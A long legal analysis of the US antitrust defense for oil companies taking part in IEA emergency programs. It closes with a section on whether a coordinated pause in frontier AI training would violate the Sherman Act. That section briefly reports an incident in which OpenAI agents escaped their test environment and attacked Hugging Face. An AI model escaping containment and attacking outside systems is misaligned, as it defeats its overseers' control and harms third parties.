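The refiner can still defeat the defense by proving that Calder acted in order to injure competition.

If the defense fails, Calder could still win the case. The refiner still has to prove an antitrust violation, and Calder can argue that the diversion was lawful under the rule of reason. Calder needs the defense most when that argument is weak, as it would be for oil sharing.

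### Who can use it, and in which cases

The defense is available to anyone in the business of producing, transporting, refining, distributing or storing petroleum products. A tanker owner qualifies, but a trading house that owns no ships or tanks would have to argue that trading is a form of distribution.

Section 252(f) doesn't mention employees, although they could go to prison for an antitrust violation. If the Justice Department charged Calder's supply expert personally, the expert would have to argue that someone who works for a refiner is "engaged in the business" of refining. A court would probably agree, since a company can act only through people.

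The Voluntary Agreement offers the defense to its participants and their approved affiliates. A refiner that helps draft a new agreement but never joins it may also have the defense for the drafting, because the statute covers developing an agreement and does not require the company to sign it.

The defense works against civil and criminal cases under the antitrust laws "or any similar State law". The Voluntary Agreement, as the Department of Energy published it in 1998, lists federal laws including the Sherman Act, the Clayton Act, the Federal Trade Commission Act and the Robinson-Patman Act, which covers price discrimination.

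The defense probably applies to FTC cases. However, the FTC often brings cases before its own administrative judge, and it could argue that such a case is not a "civil action". Congress probably did not intend that reading, which would expose companies to cases from one of the two agencies that supervise their IEA work. The defense is less certain to cover state price-gouging laws. Many states limit price increases in an emergency, and a court might not consider a price-gouging law "similar" to an antitrust law.

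Congress also kept most domestic deals out of the defense. In its 1982 memo, the Department of Justice cited a Senate Judiciary Committee report to show that the defense was not meant to cover agreements on allocating or pricing oil inside the United States, even agreements to ease shortages caused by IEA sharing. If Calder sent crude to Italy under an IEA plan and Exxon agreed to replace it in Louisiana at a fixed price, the defense probably would not cover the Louisiana deal.

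The defense also depends on when the company acted. Subsection (g) excludes conduct before EPCA became law on 22 December 1975 and conduct after the law expires or Congress repeals it. If Congress repealed section 252 tomorrow, Calder could apparently still use the defense for last year's meetings. Companies that coordinated during the eleven-week gap in early 1984 probably could not have used it for anything they did in those weeks.

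### Developing a plan and carrying one out

Section 252 protects drafting a plan more broadly than carrying one out. While companies are still developing a plan, there is no approved text to compare their conduct with, so Calder has to show only that it was helping to develop the plan under the statutory procedure and that it followed the rules. It would apparently keep that protection even if the Attorney General later rejected the plan.

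Once a plan is in force, Calder must connect each action to the approved text. If the plan lets companies lend one another tankers, Calder's loan of a tanker to Exxon counts as specified in the plan. The defense also covers actions within the plan's "reasonable contemplation", meaning those the drafters didn't list but would have expected. An agreement on who insures the borrowed tanker probably qualifies, because every loan needs such terms, but an agreement on how many tankers each company will build next year does not.

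This test referred only to an approved plan of action until 1998, when Congress added the words "voluntary agreement or", according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. Companies that advise the IEA on stock releases can therefore rely on the Voluntary Agreement itself, without a detailed plan.

The agreement is very broad in places. During an international energy supply emergency, companies may take actions "necessary or appropriate" to implement the IEA's allocation programs, subject to the agreement and the approved plans. Examples include using terminals and pipelines regardless of who owns them, exchanging refinery capacity, and raising or lowering oil production. A joint production cut by competitors is normally a per se violation, so a court would want to see how the cut served the IEA's allocation before accepting that the agreement covered it.

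### Following the rules

Section 252(f) has no exception for minor or honest mistakes. Suppose Calder recorded a call with Exxon properly but deposited the record three weeks late. The refiner could argue that Calder lost the defense for that call because of the delay alone. Calder would reply, sensibly, that Congress cannot have meant to expose companies to triple damages over late paperwork, but the section's wording doesn't support that argument.

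Mistakes by officials are less dangerous to the companies. A plaintiff could claim that the Energy Department's late notice in March 2026 broke the notice rule, but the companies have to show only that they themselves complied, and publishing the notice is the department's job. The companies could also cite the clause that preserves the defense when an official fails to act. A missing federal monitor would be more serious, because everyone in the room would know that the meeting should not go ahead.

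### What the other side must prove

Calder has the burden of proof on everything described so far, but the refiner must prove any claim that Calder acted "for the purpose of injuring competition".

The defense fails if Calder's purpose was to harm competition, but not merely because its actions had that effect. If Calder sends crude to Italy instead of Texas, it knows that Texas refiners will have less oil to compete for. If that knowledge were enough to defeat the defense, the defense would protect almost no oil sharing. A Texas refiner suing Calder would need evidence that Calder wanted to harm competition, such as an email in which an executive welcomed the diversion because it would put the refiner out of business.

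The case is harder to judge if the executive wanted both to help the IEA and to ruin the refiner, because section 252 does not specify whether the harmful purpose has to be the main one. A plaintiff would argue that any such purpose is enough to defeat the defense. Calder would argue that a company's helpful reasons for following an approved plan should outweigh one executive's spite.

The split burden helps companies because motives are hard to prove. If Calder had to prove that it had no bad purpose, it could lose over a few ambiguous emails. But the record-keeping rules give a plaintiff plenty of records to search, and Calder must keep internal documents for five years, longer than the usual four-year limit for private antitrust suits.

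In a criminal case, prosecutors must prove the antitrust offense beyond a reasonable doubt. Section 252 doesn't set a standard of proof for the defense. Calder would probably have to show that its part of the defense was more likely true than not. It is unclear what standard prosecutors would have to meet to prove that Calder acted for the purpose of injuring competition.

The oil-sharing system had never been triggered by 1998, according to the Department of Energy, so until then, at least, no court could have ruled on how the defense applies to oil that companies diverted under the system. Companies have advised the IEA and given it data since the 1970s, and someone could have sued over that work, but a refiner that loses a cargo has a much clearer injury to sue over than one whose rivals advised the IEA or gave it data.

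### Advice, a corridor conversation and a cargo swap

Suppose the IEA is planning a stock release and asks the IAB how quickly refiners could absorb the extra crude. Calder's representative answers at an approved meeting, with a federal monitor present and a full record kept. The Voluntary Agreement expressly lets participants advise the IEA at such meetings on developing, testing or implementing its emergency measures. Calder would almost certainly have the defense, as long as the answer contained no confidential data that the government hadn't cleared. Calder might not need the defense, because general advice like this is unlikely to break antitrust law.

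During the coffee break, the same representative meets a counterpart from Exxon in the corridor, and they agree to raise gasoline prices in Louisiana the following month. The defense fails on nearly every point. The voluntary agreement does not provide for such a deal, the deal concerns domestic prices, and neither company is likely to record it. The refiner could also easily show that its purpose was to injure competition. If the two only discussed prices and agreed on nothing, they might not have violated section 1 of the Sherman Act. But if both companies raised their prices soon afterward, a prosecutor could use the conversation as evidence of an agreement.

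The formal advice could still be protected despite the corridor deal, because the defense applies to particular actions. But the refiner could argue that the whole trip to Paris was a cover for price fixing, and the deal would make that easier to believe.

Companies can legitimately discuss some prices. According to the IEA history, when the agency's governing board revised its emergency rules in 1994, it left "the parties involved" to negotiate the price of shared oil, based on comparable commercial deals. If Calder were selling a diverted cargo to Shell in an emergency, the two companies would have to discuss its price. Those talks would probably be within the reasonable contemplation of a plan that covered the sale, provided the companies followed the record rules. Talks about what either company would charge motorists would fall outside it.

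The cargo swap is the hardest of the three to judge. Calder has a tanker near Louisiana carrying oil owed to a buyer in Rotterdam, and Shell has one near Rotterdam carrying oil for Louisiana. They agree by phone to swap cargoes, which saves two trips across the Atlantic. No plan mentions this particular swap.

Without an international energy supply emergency, Calder probably could not use the defense. Subsection (l) excludes international oil allocation from the defense unless the treaty requires it during such an emergency. Calder would have to defend the swap under ordinary antitrust law, where it would have a fair chance because oil companies often exchange cargoes for convenience and a single exchange may do little harm to competition.

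During an emergency, the result depends on whether the companies went through the IEA. They could submit the swap as a "closed-loop" offer, in which a supplier and a receiver have already found each other. The IEA's executive director, acting as allocation coordinator, would have to approve it before the companies carried it out. That would make it a Type 2 deal, which the second plan of action covers. Since 1986 companies have been able to submit these offers at almost any time in the monthly allocation cycle, a change the IEA says was partly meant to reduce antitrust risks.

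If they didn't submit the swap, it would look like a Type 1 deal, made on their own account. Calder's best argument would be that the Voluntary Agreement itself allows joint use of tankers to avoid "long hauling" and "cross hauling", as the swap does. The refiner would reply that Type 1 deals need the 90-day review by Congress first. Calder could answer that the Voluntary Agreement is older than the 1985 review rule, but this argument is risky because the Attorney General has amended the agreement since then. Even if Calder reported the swap to the government on time, it would still have to meet all the conditions in section 252(f).

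### Broken contracts

Sharing oil can lead to suits for breach of contract as well as antitrust cases. If Calder sends Italy a cargo it had promised to a power company in Boston, the power company can sue. Section 252(j) gives Calder a separate defense if the breach was "caused predominantly" by action taken during an international energy supply emergency to carry out an approved agreement or plan.

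Suppose Calder owed the power company 100,000 barrels and delivered 20,000. If the IEA diversion accounted for 60,000 of the missing barrels and a refinery fire for the other 20,000, the diversion was the main cause and the defense should work. If the fire accounted for 60,000 and the diversion for 20,000, the defense would probably fail.

This defense is wider than the antitrust one in that its wording doesn't require the company that broke the contract to have taken the emergency action itself. A heating oil distributor that broke its contracts with customers because Calder had diverted its supply might therefore be able to use the defense without having joined the Voluntary Agreement.

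The contract defense is narrower in another respect, because it covers only actions taken during an international energy supply emergency, which begins only when the President determines that the treaty requires oil sharing. If Calder broke a contract while helping with a stock release and there was no oil sharing, the text appears to give it no contract defense.

The 1982 Justice Department memo gives some reason to question this reading. It quotes the subsection as covering action taken during an emergency "or to carry out" an agreement or plan. With that "or", the defense would apply to approved work at any time, including a stock release. But the "or" is probably a copying error. The text in the U.S. Code doesn't have it, and the amendment notes record no change to the wording. The memo's version would also excuse a breach caused by any action during an emergency, even action unrelated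 to the IEA.

When Congress widened the antitrust defense in 1998 to cover stock releases, it left the contract defense in subsection (j) unchanged. It may have overlooked the problem, or seen little need for a change because governments put extra oil on the market in a stock release, so companies should rarely have to take oil from existing customers. The narrow reading therefore seems right. A company left without the defense under that reading would have to rely on its contract's emergency clause or on general contract law, which excuses a seller more readily when a government ordered the diversion than when the seller volunteered.

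The defense also applies only in US federal and state courts. Many international oil contracts send disputes to arbitration or to the English courts, which would not have to accept it.

The IEA set up its own arbitration system, the Dispute Settlement Centre, in 1980. The companies had proposed it in 1977, partly because obeying a mandatory order might bring them into conflict with their customers. Governments refused to accept liability for the companies' costs. The Centre handles only disputes between the parties to an oil sale or exchange made under the sharing system, and only if both sides agree to use it. It could settle a dispute between Calder and its new Italian customer over freight costs, but probably not the Boston power company's claim. As of the mid-1990s, the Centre had never heard a case.

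### European competition law

The section 252 defense does not bind courts or regulators outside the United States. The IAB usually meets in Paris, and many of the cargoes it would help redirect would be headed for European ports, so the companies needed separate protection from Europe's competition rules.

Article 85 of the Treaty of Rome prohibited agreements that restricted competition, much like section 1 of the Sherman Act. The article let the European Commission exempt agreements that improved the production or distribution of goods, gave consumers a fair share of the benefit, went no further than necessary and left substantial competition in place. Several companies applied for an exemption because they no longer believed the Commission's 1976 letter would protect them.

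The oil companies received an exemption from European competition law on 12 December 1983, in the European Commission's *Commission Decision Concerning a Proceeding under Article 85 of the EEC Treaty* (1983), which covered the IEA's emergency oil-sharing system. In February 1994 the Commission extended the exemption for a second ten-year term. Like the American defense, it came with conditions. According to the IEA history, both EU competition monitors and American antitrust monitors have taken part in the work of the IEA's Industry Advisory Board.

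The exemption had advantages for companies over the American defense. The Commission had decided in advance that the cooperation was lawful, so a company sued in Europe could cite that decision and show that it had met the conditions. The ten-year terms also made planning easier than Congress's frequent renewals of the American defense did.

The second term would have ended around the beginning of 2004. In May of that year, the EU stopped granting this kind of exemption on application. Companies must now judge for themselves whether their cooperation meets the conditions, and prove that it does if someone challenges it. Unless the Commission renewed the IEA exemption before then, oil companies' position under European law is now closer to that of a defendant under section 252(f), except that they have no approved agreement to rely on.

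A US company can therefore meet every condition of the American defense and still face a case in Europe. If a Dutch refiner sued Calder in the Netherlands over the oil that Calder had swapped with Shell, the court would apply EU and Dutch competition law. The US Attorney General's approval of a plan would at most help explain why the companies had acted together.

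## When the emergency powers switch on, and how the defense has been used

The Section 252 defense normally covers little more than planning, advice and approved exchanges of data. If the President finds that the IEA treaty requires its members to share oil, the defense also covers joint decisions by competing companies about how to use their ships, refineries and oil fields. No President seems to have made that finding, because the IEA has responded to shortages by releasing emergency stocks instead. Until 1998, US law protected companies only for work on oil sharing, so the defense did not cover work on the stock releases that governments were actually using.

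### What the President must find

An international energy supply emergency begins on the day the President determines that chapters III and IV of the treaty require members to allocate oil among themselves. A war or a jump in the oil price is not enough. The U.S. Code limits the emergency to 90 days, but the President can renew it for another 90 days any number of times by making the determination again. Each determination must appear in the Federal Register.

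The treaty measures a shortage by volume, not price. In *Renewal of Authorities for U.S. Participation in the International Energy Program*, Mendelowitz (1988) told a House subcommittee on GAO's behalf that a shortage of between 7 and 12 percent across the group obliges every member to cut its consumption by 7 percent, and a larger shortage by 10 percent. Members cover the rest of the gap from their emergency reserves. If they normally use 100 units a day and lose 10, they save 7 and take 3 from reserves. The treaty also provides for sharing oil, because most of the loss may fall on a few countries, which would otherwise bid against everyone else for spare cargoes.

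Under section 251 of EPCA, the President can also order companies to send oil abroad in an emergency, in amounts and at prices set by a presidential rule. The IEA must have activated oil sharing, and the President must send Congress the rule and a finding that the treaty requires it. The rule can last no more than 12 months after Congress receives it.

### What companies could do together

Once the Energy Department notifies the companies of an emergency, section 6 of the Voluntary Agreement lets them act together to carry out the IEA's allocation. They can pool ships and storage to avoid waste such as split cargoes and days waiting in port. If Calder Oil and Exxon each had half a cargo for Japan, they could load both halves onto Calder's ship and store the oil in Shell's tanks there. Exxon's ship could then carry oil to Italy.

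Companies can also agree to change how much oil they produce and what they make from it. If Europe were short of diesel, Calder could adjust its refinery to make more diesel while Exxon made more gasoline, and the two could exchange components. The agreement probably allows joint production cuts as well as increases, because redirecting crude and ships can force some fields and refineries to slow down while others speed up.

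When the emergency ends, companies can't begin anything new under section 6. They have 90 days to finish earlier work, and the Energy Department can extend that period if the Attorney General agrees.

The defense would remove a legal risk of sharing oil but not the commercial risk. If Calder gives up a cargo and a rival does not, Calder may lose customers to that rival. A domestic allocation program could have spread the burden, but Congress let it expire in 1981. Companies outside the IEA's reporting group, which had made no commitment to share, accounted for about half of American oil production and net imports, according to Mendelowitz. In a survey described in GAO's *Status Of U.S. Participation In The International Energy Agency's Emergency Sharing System* (1985), 12 of 15 American companies thought the government should at least be ready to ensure that voluntary sharing did not burden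 some firms unfairly. The Energy Department believed that the market and the government's own oil stocks would make this unnecessary. So companies might have held back from sharing in a real emergency even with full antitrust protection.

### The dispute over ordinary trades

The Voluntary Agreement describes these joint actions in general terms because the government wrote it in 1976, before the IEA had worked out the details of oil sharing. In 1979 the Energy Department began drafting a second plan of action to tell companies more exactly what they could do. Approval took until 1988. A major cause of the delay was a dispute over whether the defense should cover trades the IEA calls Type 1.

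In a Type 1 trade, a company acts without a specific request from the IEA. If Calder hears that Japan is short of oil and sells a cargo there because the price is good, that is a Type 1 trade. If Calder offers the cargo to the IEA, which matches it with a Japanese buyer, the trade is Type 2.

Most of the oil in an emergency would move through Type 1 trades. Mendelowitz cited an analyst who estimated from the IEA's tests that reallocation would probably involve no more than 5 percent of normal trade. A plan that protected only reallocation deals would leave out nearly everything else the companies did.

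The Energy Department's drafts of 1981 and 1983 both excluded Type 1 trades, and the companies objected each time. They argued that the IEA might urge them to ship oil quickly to countries short of it, before it had calculated who owed what to whom. If a dozen companies followed that advice and shipped oil from Europe to Japan, a European buyer could claim that they had conspired. The companies would face the same antitrust risk as in a Type 2 deal, but without the defense.

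The IEA supported them because it expected companies to make a large share of the necessary shipments on their own. Without protection, companies might hesitate, or hold their cargoes back to submit as formal Type 2 offers, which would slow the response and overwhelm the IEA's staff.

The Energy Department replied in 1983 that it could not protect every Type 1 trade, because many would have happened anyway. It was willing to consider protecting some if anyone could devise a way to tell which ones deserved it. GAO also warned that companies might break contracts to sell at higher prices and then claim the defense, and that paperwork might overwhelm government monitors. Supporters answered that companies would seek protection for only a small proportion of their trades.

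In late 1984 and early 1985 the Reagan administration reversed its position and prepared to extend the defense to certain Type 1 trades. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Oil Antitrust Exemption Proposed* (1985), the draft required only that a trade be "based on information supplied by the IEA". The FTC dissented, but the Justice Department agreed not to oppose the change. Senator Howard Metzenbaum said the change would turn EPCA into "the energy price-fixing and cartel act". An Energy Department official told the newspaper that prices would instead rise because of the delay in clearing every trade through the IEA.

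Both camps admitted that they could not reliably distinguish trades that served the IEA's purpose from trades made purely for profit. There may be no reliable way to do so, because in a shortage the countries that have lost the most oil often offer the highest prices, so the most profitable sale can also be the most helpful one. Officials who examined such a sale afterward would have had to rely largely on the company's account of its motives.

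Congress responded in July 1985 by requiring the 90-day review of any plan that protects Type 1 trades. (The newspaper, writing before the bill became law, gave the period as 60 days.) Metzenbaum proposed the amendment, and Senator James McClure, who had defended the administration's plan, voted for it. The review gave opponents a public chance to attack the protection but did not forbid it.

The administration eventually dropped the idea and turned to closed-loop offers, which let companies submit a trade they had already arranged and make it a Type 2 deal. The Second Plan of Action covered only Type 2, so it did not need the 90-day review, and the Attorney General added it to the Voluntary Agreement in 1988.

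That February, GAO reported that under the plan companies would also have to try to persuade some countries to lift their "blocking statutes", laws that stopped companies from giving the American government information about their affiliates there. Otherwise, the antitrust agencies might see only the American half of a deal. The plan has no effect until the President determines that an emergency exists.

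### Meetings and rehearsals

Companies had meanwhile been using the agreement for meetings, data reports and tests of the sharing system. The IEA had held seven tests by September 1993, according to GAO (1993). Under the safeguards, meetings could not go ahead until the US government had cleared the companies' attendance. Some companies told GAO around 1981 that clearance did not always come in time.

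In the 1983 test, up to four American agencies sent observers to the daily managers' meetings, along with a court reporter, to monitor one or two Americans. Experts matching cargoes in a crowded room had to limit side conversations so the observers could keep a proper record, and the Americans had to stop work to update their phone logs. The ISAG, the group of company experts that ran the matching, complained that all this discouraged managers from calling short, informal meetings.

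Antitrust officials replied that the law required the monitoring and that the companies' own lawyers had sometimes asked for more observers. An official of a major American oil company thought the observers had done a good job and blamed the crowded rooms. The ISAG said the requirements had improved since the previous test but were still somewhat burdensome. The tests showed that close monitoring could work, though more slowly, when no real oil was involved, but they could not show whether it would work in a crisis, when delays would affect real cargoes and profits.

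Oversight in Washington was less thorough. GAO calculated in a 1985 review that the Justice Department and the FTC should each have sent Congress at least six reports on the companies' IEA work since January 1982. The Justice Department had sent five and the FTC four.

### Shortages below the trigger

Congress had created the defense for the sharing system, which stayed unused because real shortages did not meet its conditions. After the Iranian revolution, the price of crude rose from $13 a barrel in September 1978 to $32 two years later, but the loss of oil was too small to trigger sharing. IEA members agreed to cut demand by about 5 percent and failed to do it.

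Six large multinationals told GAO that they had spread the shortage by dividing crude among their own domestic and foreign affiliates in a way that resembled the treaty's system. This left the United States with less oil. The companies did not need an antitrust defense because each was moving oil within its own corporate group.

The experience led the IEA to look for a way to respond to smaller shortages. In July 1984, with strong American encouragement, its members agreed on procedures for coordinated stock releases. But Section 252 covered only the treaty's provisions on oil sharing and information. The United States had persuaded its allies to rely more on emergency stocks before extending the defense to companies that helped plan their use.

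That became a practical problem after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The IEA judged that the embargo on Iraqi and Kuwaiti oil had removed too little supply to trigger sharing. It did not release stocks then either, and GAO later asked whether an early release would have limited the economic damage from high prices.

On 11 January 1991, days before the allied attack on Iraq, IEA members adopted a plan to make 2.5 million barrels a day available. They would supply 2 million from government and commercial stocks and save the rest by cutting demand and switching fuels. The United States contributed 17 million barrels from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stockpile. According to the Department of Energy, the IEA could not ask American companies for their views while it was preparing the plan, because of the limits in section 252.

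An American company that advised the IEA on the plan would not necessarily have broken antitrust law, but it would have had no approved procedure to follow and could not have used the antitrust defense if someone sued. It is hard to say how much the IEA lost by not asking companies for advice. Its members thought the plan had succeeded, and they had adopted it because they expected a shortage, when oil was not yet scarce. In a real shortage, bad advice or a lack of advice might have mattered much more.

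### The 1998 amendment

The gap lasted another seven years. In 1995 the IEA's governing board decided that members would consider coordinated stock releases before oil sharing in any disruption, which made a defense limited to sharing still less useful. Congress finally extended it in Public Law 105-177, enacted on 1 June 1998. (The Energy Department's notice of the change misprints the number in places as 105-77.)

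The law replaced section 252's references to the treaty's allocation and information provisions with a broader term, "international emergency response provisions". The term includes the release of stocks that governments hold or control and "complementary actions taken by governments" during an existing or impending disruption.

The government then amended the Voluntary Agreement to match, in the July exchange of letters that led to the notice of 4 August. The antitrust agencies accepted the draft, though it was unfinished. The FTC's staff expected industry meetings that fall to settle the missing details, which would go into later amendments, and the Justice Department expected to help write further amendments "as needed". It is unclear whether the agencies ever helped write any. If not, the rules for a stock release are still the general ones that the FTC's staff thought incomplete.

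The amendment lets companies advise the IEA on stock releases, test the procedures and exchange approved data, but it did not extend the joint actions in section 6 to stock releases. Calder and Exxon still cannot use the defense to pool their tankers for a stock release, unless perhaps the government approves a plan of action that allows it. The amendment also leaves out oil that companies hold purely for their own business. The 1991 plan relied partly on commercial stocks, and the defense probably still would not protect an agreement among rivals to sell such stocks together.

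### The release of March 2026

IEA members took collective action in 1991, 2005, 2011 and twice in 2022. Their largest release came in 2026, after war with Iran had almost stopped shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about 20 million barrels a day, a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. On 11 March the IEA's 32 members agreed unanimously to release up to 400 million barrels, equal to about 20 days of normal traffic through the strait. Crude had risen above $100 a barrel earlier that week, according to Axios' *International agency announces historic oil release amid Iran war*.

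Countries then submitted their own plans for carrying out the release. The IEA (2026) expected stocks in Asia and Oceania to become available immediately, and those in Europe and the Americas from the end of March. Contributions later reached 426 million barrels, as the IEA (2026) reported in a country-by-country list:

| Source of the oil | Million barrels |
|---|---|
| Stocks held by governments and public bodies | 280 |
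| Stocks that governments require companies to hold | 119 |
| Extra production | 28 |

These figures were provisional, and they add up to 427 because of rounding. The United States supplied 172.2 million barrels, about 40 percent of the total and ten times its contribution in 1991. All of it was crude oil from public stocks.

The IEA did not describe any of this as oil sharing. Under the treaty's sharing system, a formula would have set each country's right to oil, whereas in 2026 each country proposed its own contribution. The Energy Department also kept publishing notices of industry meetings, including the June meeting. In a declared emergency, it would not have had to notify the public. The President therefore very likely made no determination, and the IEA has very likely still never used oil sharing.

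The IEA called the disruption the largest in the history of the oil market, so some members may have approached or passed the 7 percent trigger. The 1995 decision to consider stocks first would help explain why the IEA did not use sharing. A large stock release also reduces the shortage that sharing is meant to divide among members.

For American companies, the difference between a stock release and an emergency determined by the President was considerable:

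| What companies might want to do | Stock release, as in March 2026 | International energy supply emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Advise the IEA at monitored meetings | Covered | Covered |
| Treat the ISAG's work as one continuous meeting | Allowed if the IEA convenes the group | Allowed |
| Exchange confidential data | Only types approved in advance | Types that the agreement and approved plans reasonably require |
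| Share tankers, storage or refineries | Not covered by section 6 | Covered if it helps carry out the allocation |
| Agree to change production | Not covered by section 6 | Covered if it helps carry out the allocation |
| Use the Second Plan of Action | No | Yes |
| Break a contract to help the IEA | Probably no contract defense | Contract defense available |

The President also could not use section 251 to order companies to send oil abroad.

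It is less clear what the companies did. The IAB was due to meet two weeks after the decision and again in June. To keep the defense, any companies that advised the IEA before 11 March would have needed an earlier meeting with a federal monitor present. The IEA's two accounts of the release mention no joint action by American companies.

The companies may not have needed antitrust protection. The American oil came from the government, so no company had to give up its own supplies, and each could take oil from the reserve without consulting its competitors. Companies in countries such as Italy, Spain and Japan drew on stocks that their governments require them to hold. The defense probably covers advice to the IEA on releasing such stocks, because governments control them, but not an agreement between Exxon's and Shell's affiliates about how much each would sell.

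The extra production came from Canada, which promised 23.6 million barrels, and Mexico, which promised 3.9 million. American producers were also free to pump more oil, but each had to decide on its own. Section 6 would not have protected an agreement among them to increase production, even during the largest supply disruption on record.

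## Would a joint halt to AI training break US antitrust law?

An agreement among the leading AI developers to stop training their most capable models would probably violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, at least if the companies made it on their own and it did little except stop the training. No court has ruled on such an agreement, and there are serious arguments that it would be lawful. The developers would have to win on those arguments alone, because they have no equivalent of the government-approved agreements that oil companies can rely on under Section 252.

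### What the developers have proposed

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, raised the idea of a joint pause in June 2026. It was worried about "recursive self-improvement", the point at which an AI system could design and build its own successor without human help. In *When AI builds itself*, the company wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers with models at or near the frontier of AI capability verifiably did the same.

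Anthropic thought a meaningful pause would need several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. The developers would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Checking would be hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a company that kept training in secret could end up in the lead.

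In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI developers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter says that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks (quoted in Reece 2026). According to The Indian Express, the signers, who included senior employees, acknowledged the competitive pressure against slowing down alone and asked governments to support a global effort.

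The same month, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from the closed environment in which the company was testing them, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the incident as one of his two main reasons for wanting to slow down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed three steps:

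1. Each developer gives independent evaluators lasting access to its systems, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this by itself.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", but a halt does appear in the third step. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Amodei also acknowledged that parts of the second step were "legally challenging" and asked the government to mediate or grant a narrow antitrust waiver.

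Three rival chief executives replied within hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok chatbot, wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI also expressed support, and Altman promised to let independent evaluators into his company too, as Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin, in a statement reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

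Amodei has since moved further from a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

### From pausing alone to stopping together

The legal risk depends mostly on how much of its own freedom each developer gives up to its rivals:

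| Conduct | Example | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| One firm pausing alone | Anthropic postpones its next model | Very low, because there is no agreement |
| Safety collaboration | Developers share test results, and each sets its own schedule | Usually low |
| Pacing agreement | Developers cap the computing power that each may use for training | High, though it depends on the design |
| Training halt | Developers all stop training their most capable models for six months | Highest |

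A company can slow down by itself for any reason. Anthropic did so in autumn 2026, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article from Tech Trenches, Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. It also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable.

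The newsletter complained that nobody outside Anthropic could check the original date or the new one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a related point about earlier pauses, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". But pacing across companies creates the antitrust problem.

Safety collaboration avoids most of the antitrust risk of a joint halt. Holland & Knight, a law firm that analyzed the pacing proposals, contrasted agreeing to slow down together with agreeing to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timeline. A court would look at the research agreement much more favorably. Some risk would remain if the researchers told one another when their companies planned to release new models, since a company that knows it has six months before a rival's launch has less reason to hurry.

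A pacing agreement could limit computing power, the design of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI. It could also set checkpoints, so that a model able to break into computer networks, for example, would have to pass certain safety tests before its developer trained it further. Checkpoints let a developer move as fast as it can pass the tests, whereas a cap on computing power slows every developer, including those whose models are safe.

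### Is there an agreement?

Section 1 applies only to companies that act together. If four developers read the same alarming test results and each decides on its own to stop training, none has violated Section 1, even if each expected the others to do the same. The Supreme Court has long held that parallel conduct does not by itself prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), it added that a plaintiff must allege facts that suggest an agreement before the case can proceed.

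Courts can find an agreement without a contract or a secret meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, and asked them to make competing cinemas charge a minimum ticket price. They largely did. Although there was no direct evidence that the distributors had spoken to one another, the Supreme Court found an agreement because each knew that the plan called for joint action and took part in it.

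Amodei's essay was a similar invitation in some respects. He proposed a plan that would work only if his rivals joined, and three of them publicly supported it the same day. A plaintiff could also point out that slowing down alone is against a developer's commercial interest, so one that does may be counting on the others to follow.

However, the distributors in 1939 imposed the prices, and it is much less clear that the developers have carried out any common plan. Altman's most specific promise concerned evaluators, who do not limit how much a company produces. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, wrote that the three executives had endorsed "variations" of the proposal, so they may not have agreed on any one version. Anthropic released a new model ten days after the essay and two more in November. OpenAI did pause some of its training in the summer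 and again in September, but each time in response to an incident with its own agents.

The July letter is weaker evidence, because a researcher's signature on an open letter does not usually commit their employer to anything. A signature from someone who can set the company's training schedule would matter more, and Anthropic has acknowledged that some of its senior leaders signed.

A proposal can cause legal trouble even if nobody accepts it. The FTC treats an invitation to collude as an unfair method of competition under section 5 of the FTC Act, which private plaintiffs cannot sue under. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had signaled on a call with stock analysts that the company would end its price war if its only rival cooperated. Anthropic's June statement was also a conditional offer to rivals, but the FTC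 would have a much harder case against it, because Anthropic was discussing a verification system that did not exist yet and invited governments and outside researchers to take part.

Developers who agreed to halt training would have trouble denying the agreement. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, examined a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the others, which stop work on similar models. Everyone resumes after the developer fixes the problem. Felstead noted that commitments, notices, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a pause effective, but would also prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

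In one version of the scheme, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and orders the pauses. Rivals have no direct contract with each other. Felstead considered this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Courts have also found that rivals had an agreement when they made separate deals with the same middleman and each depended on the others to go along.

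### Is a halt a limit on output?

If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI signed a contract to train no model above a certain size for six months and to let inspectors into their data centers, a plaintiff would call it an agreement to limit output. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court described such agreements as "ordinarily" illegal per se.

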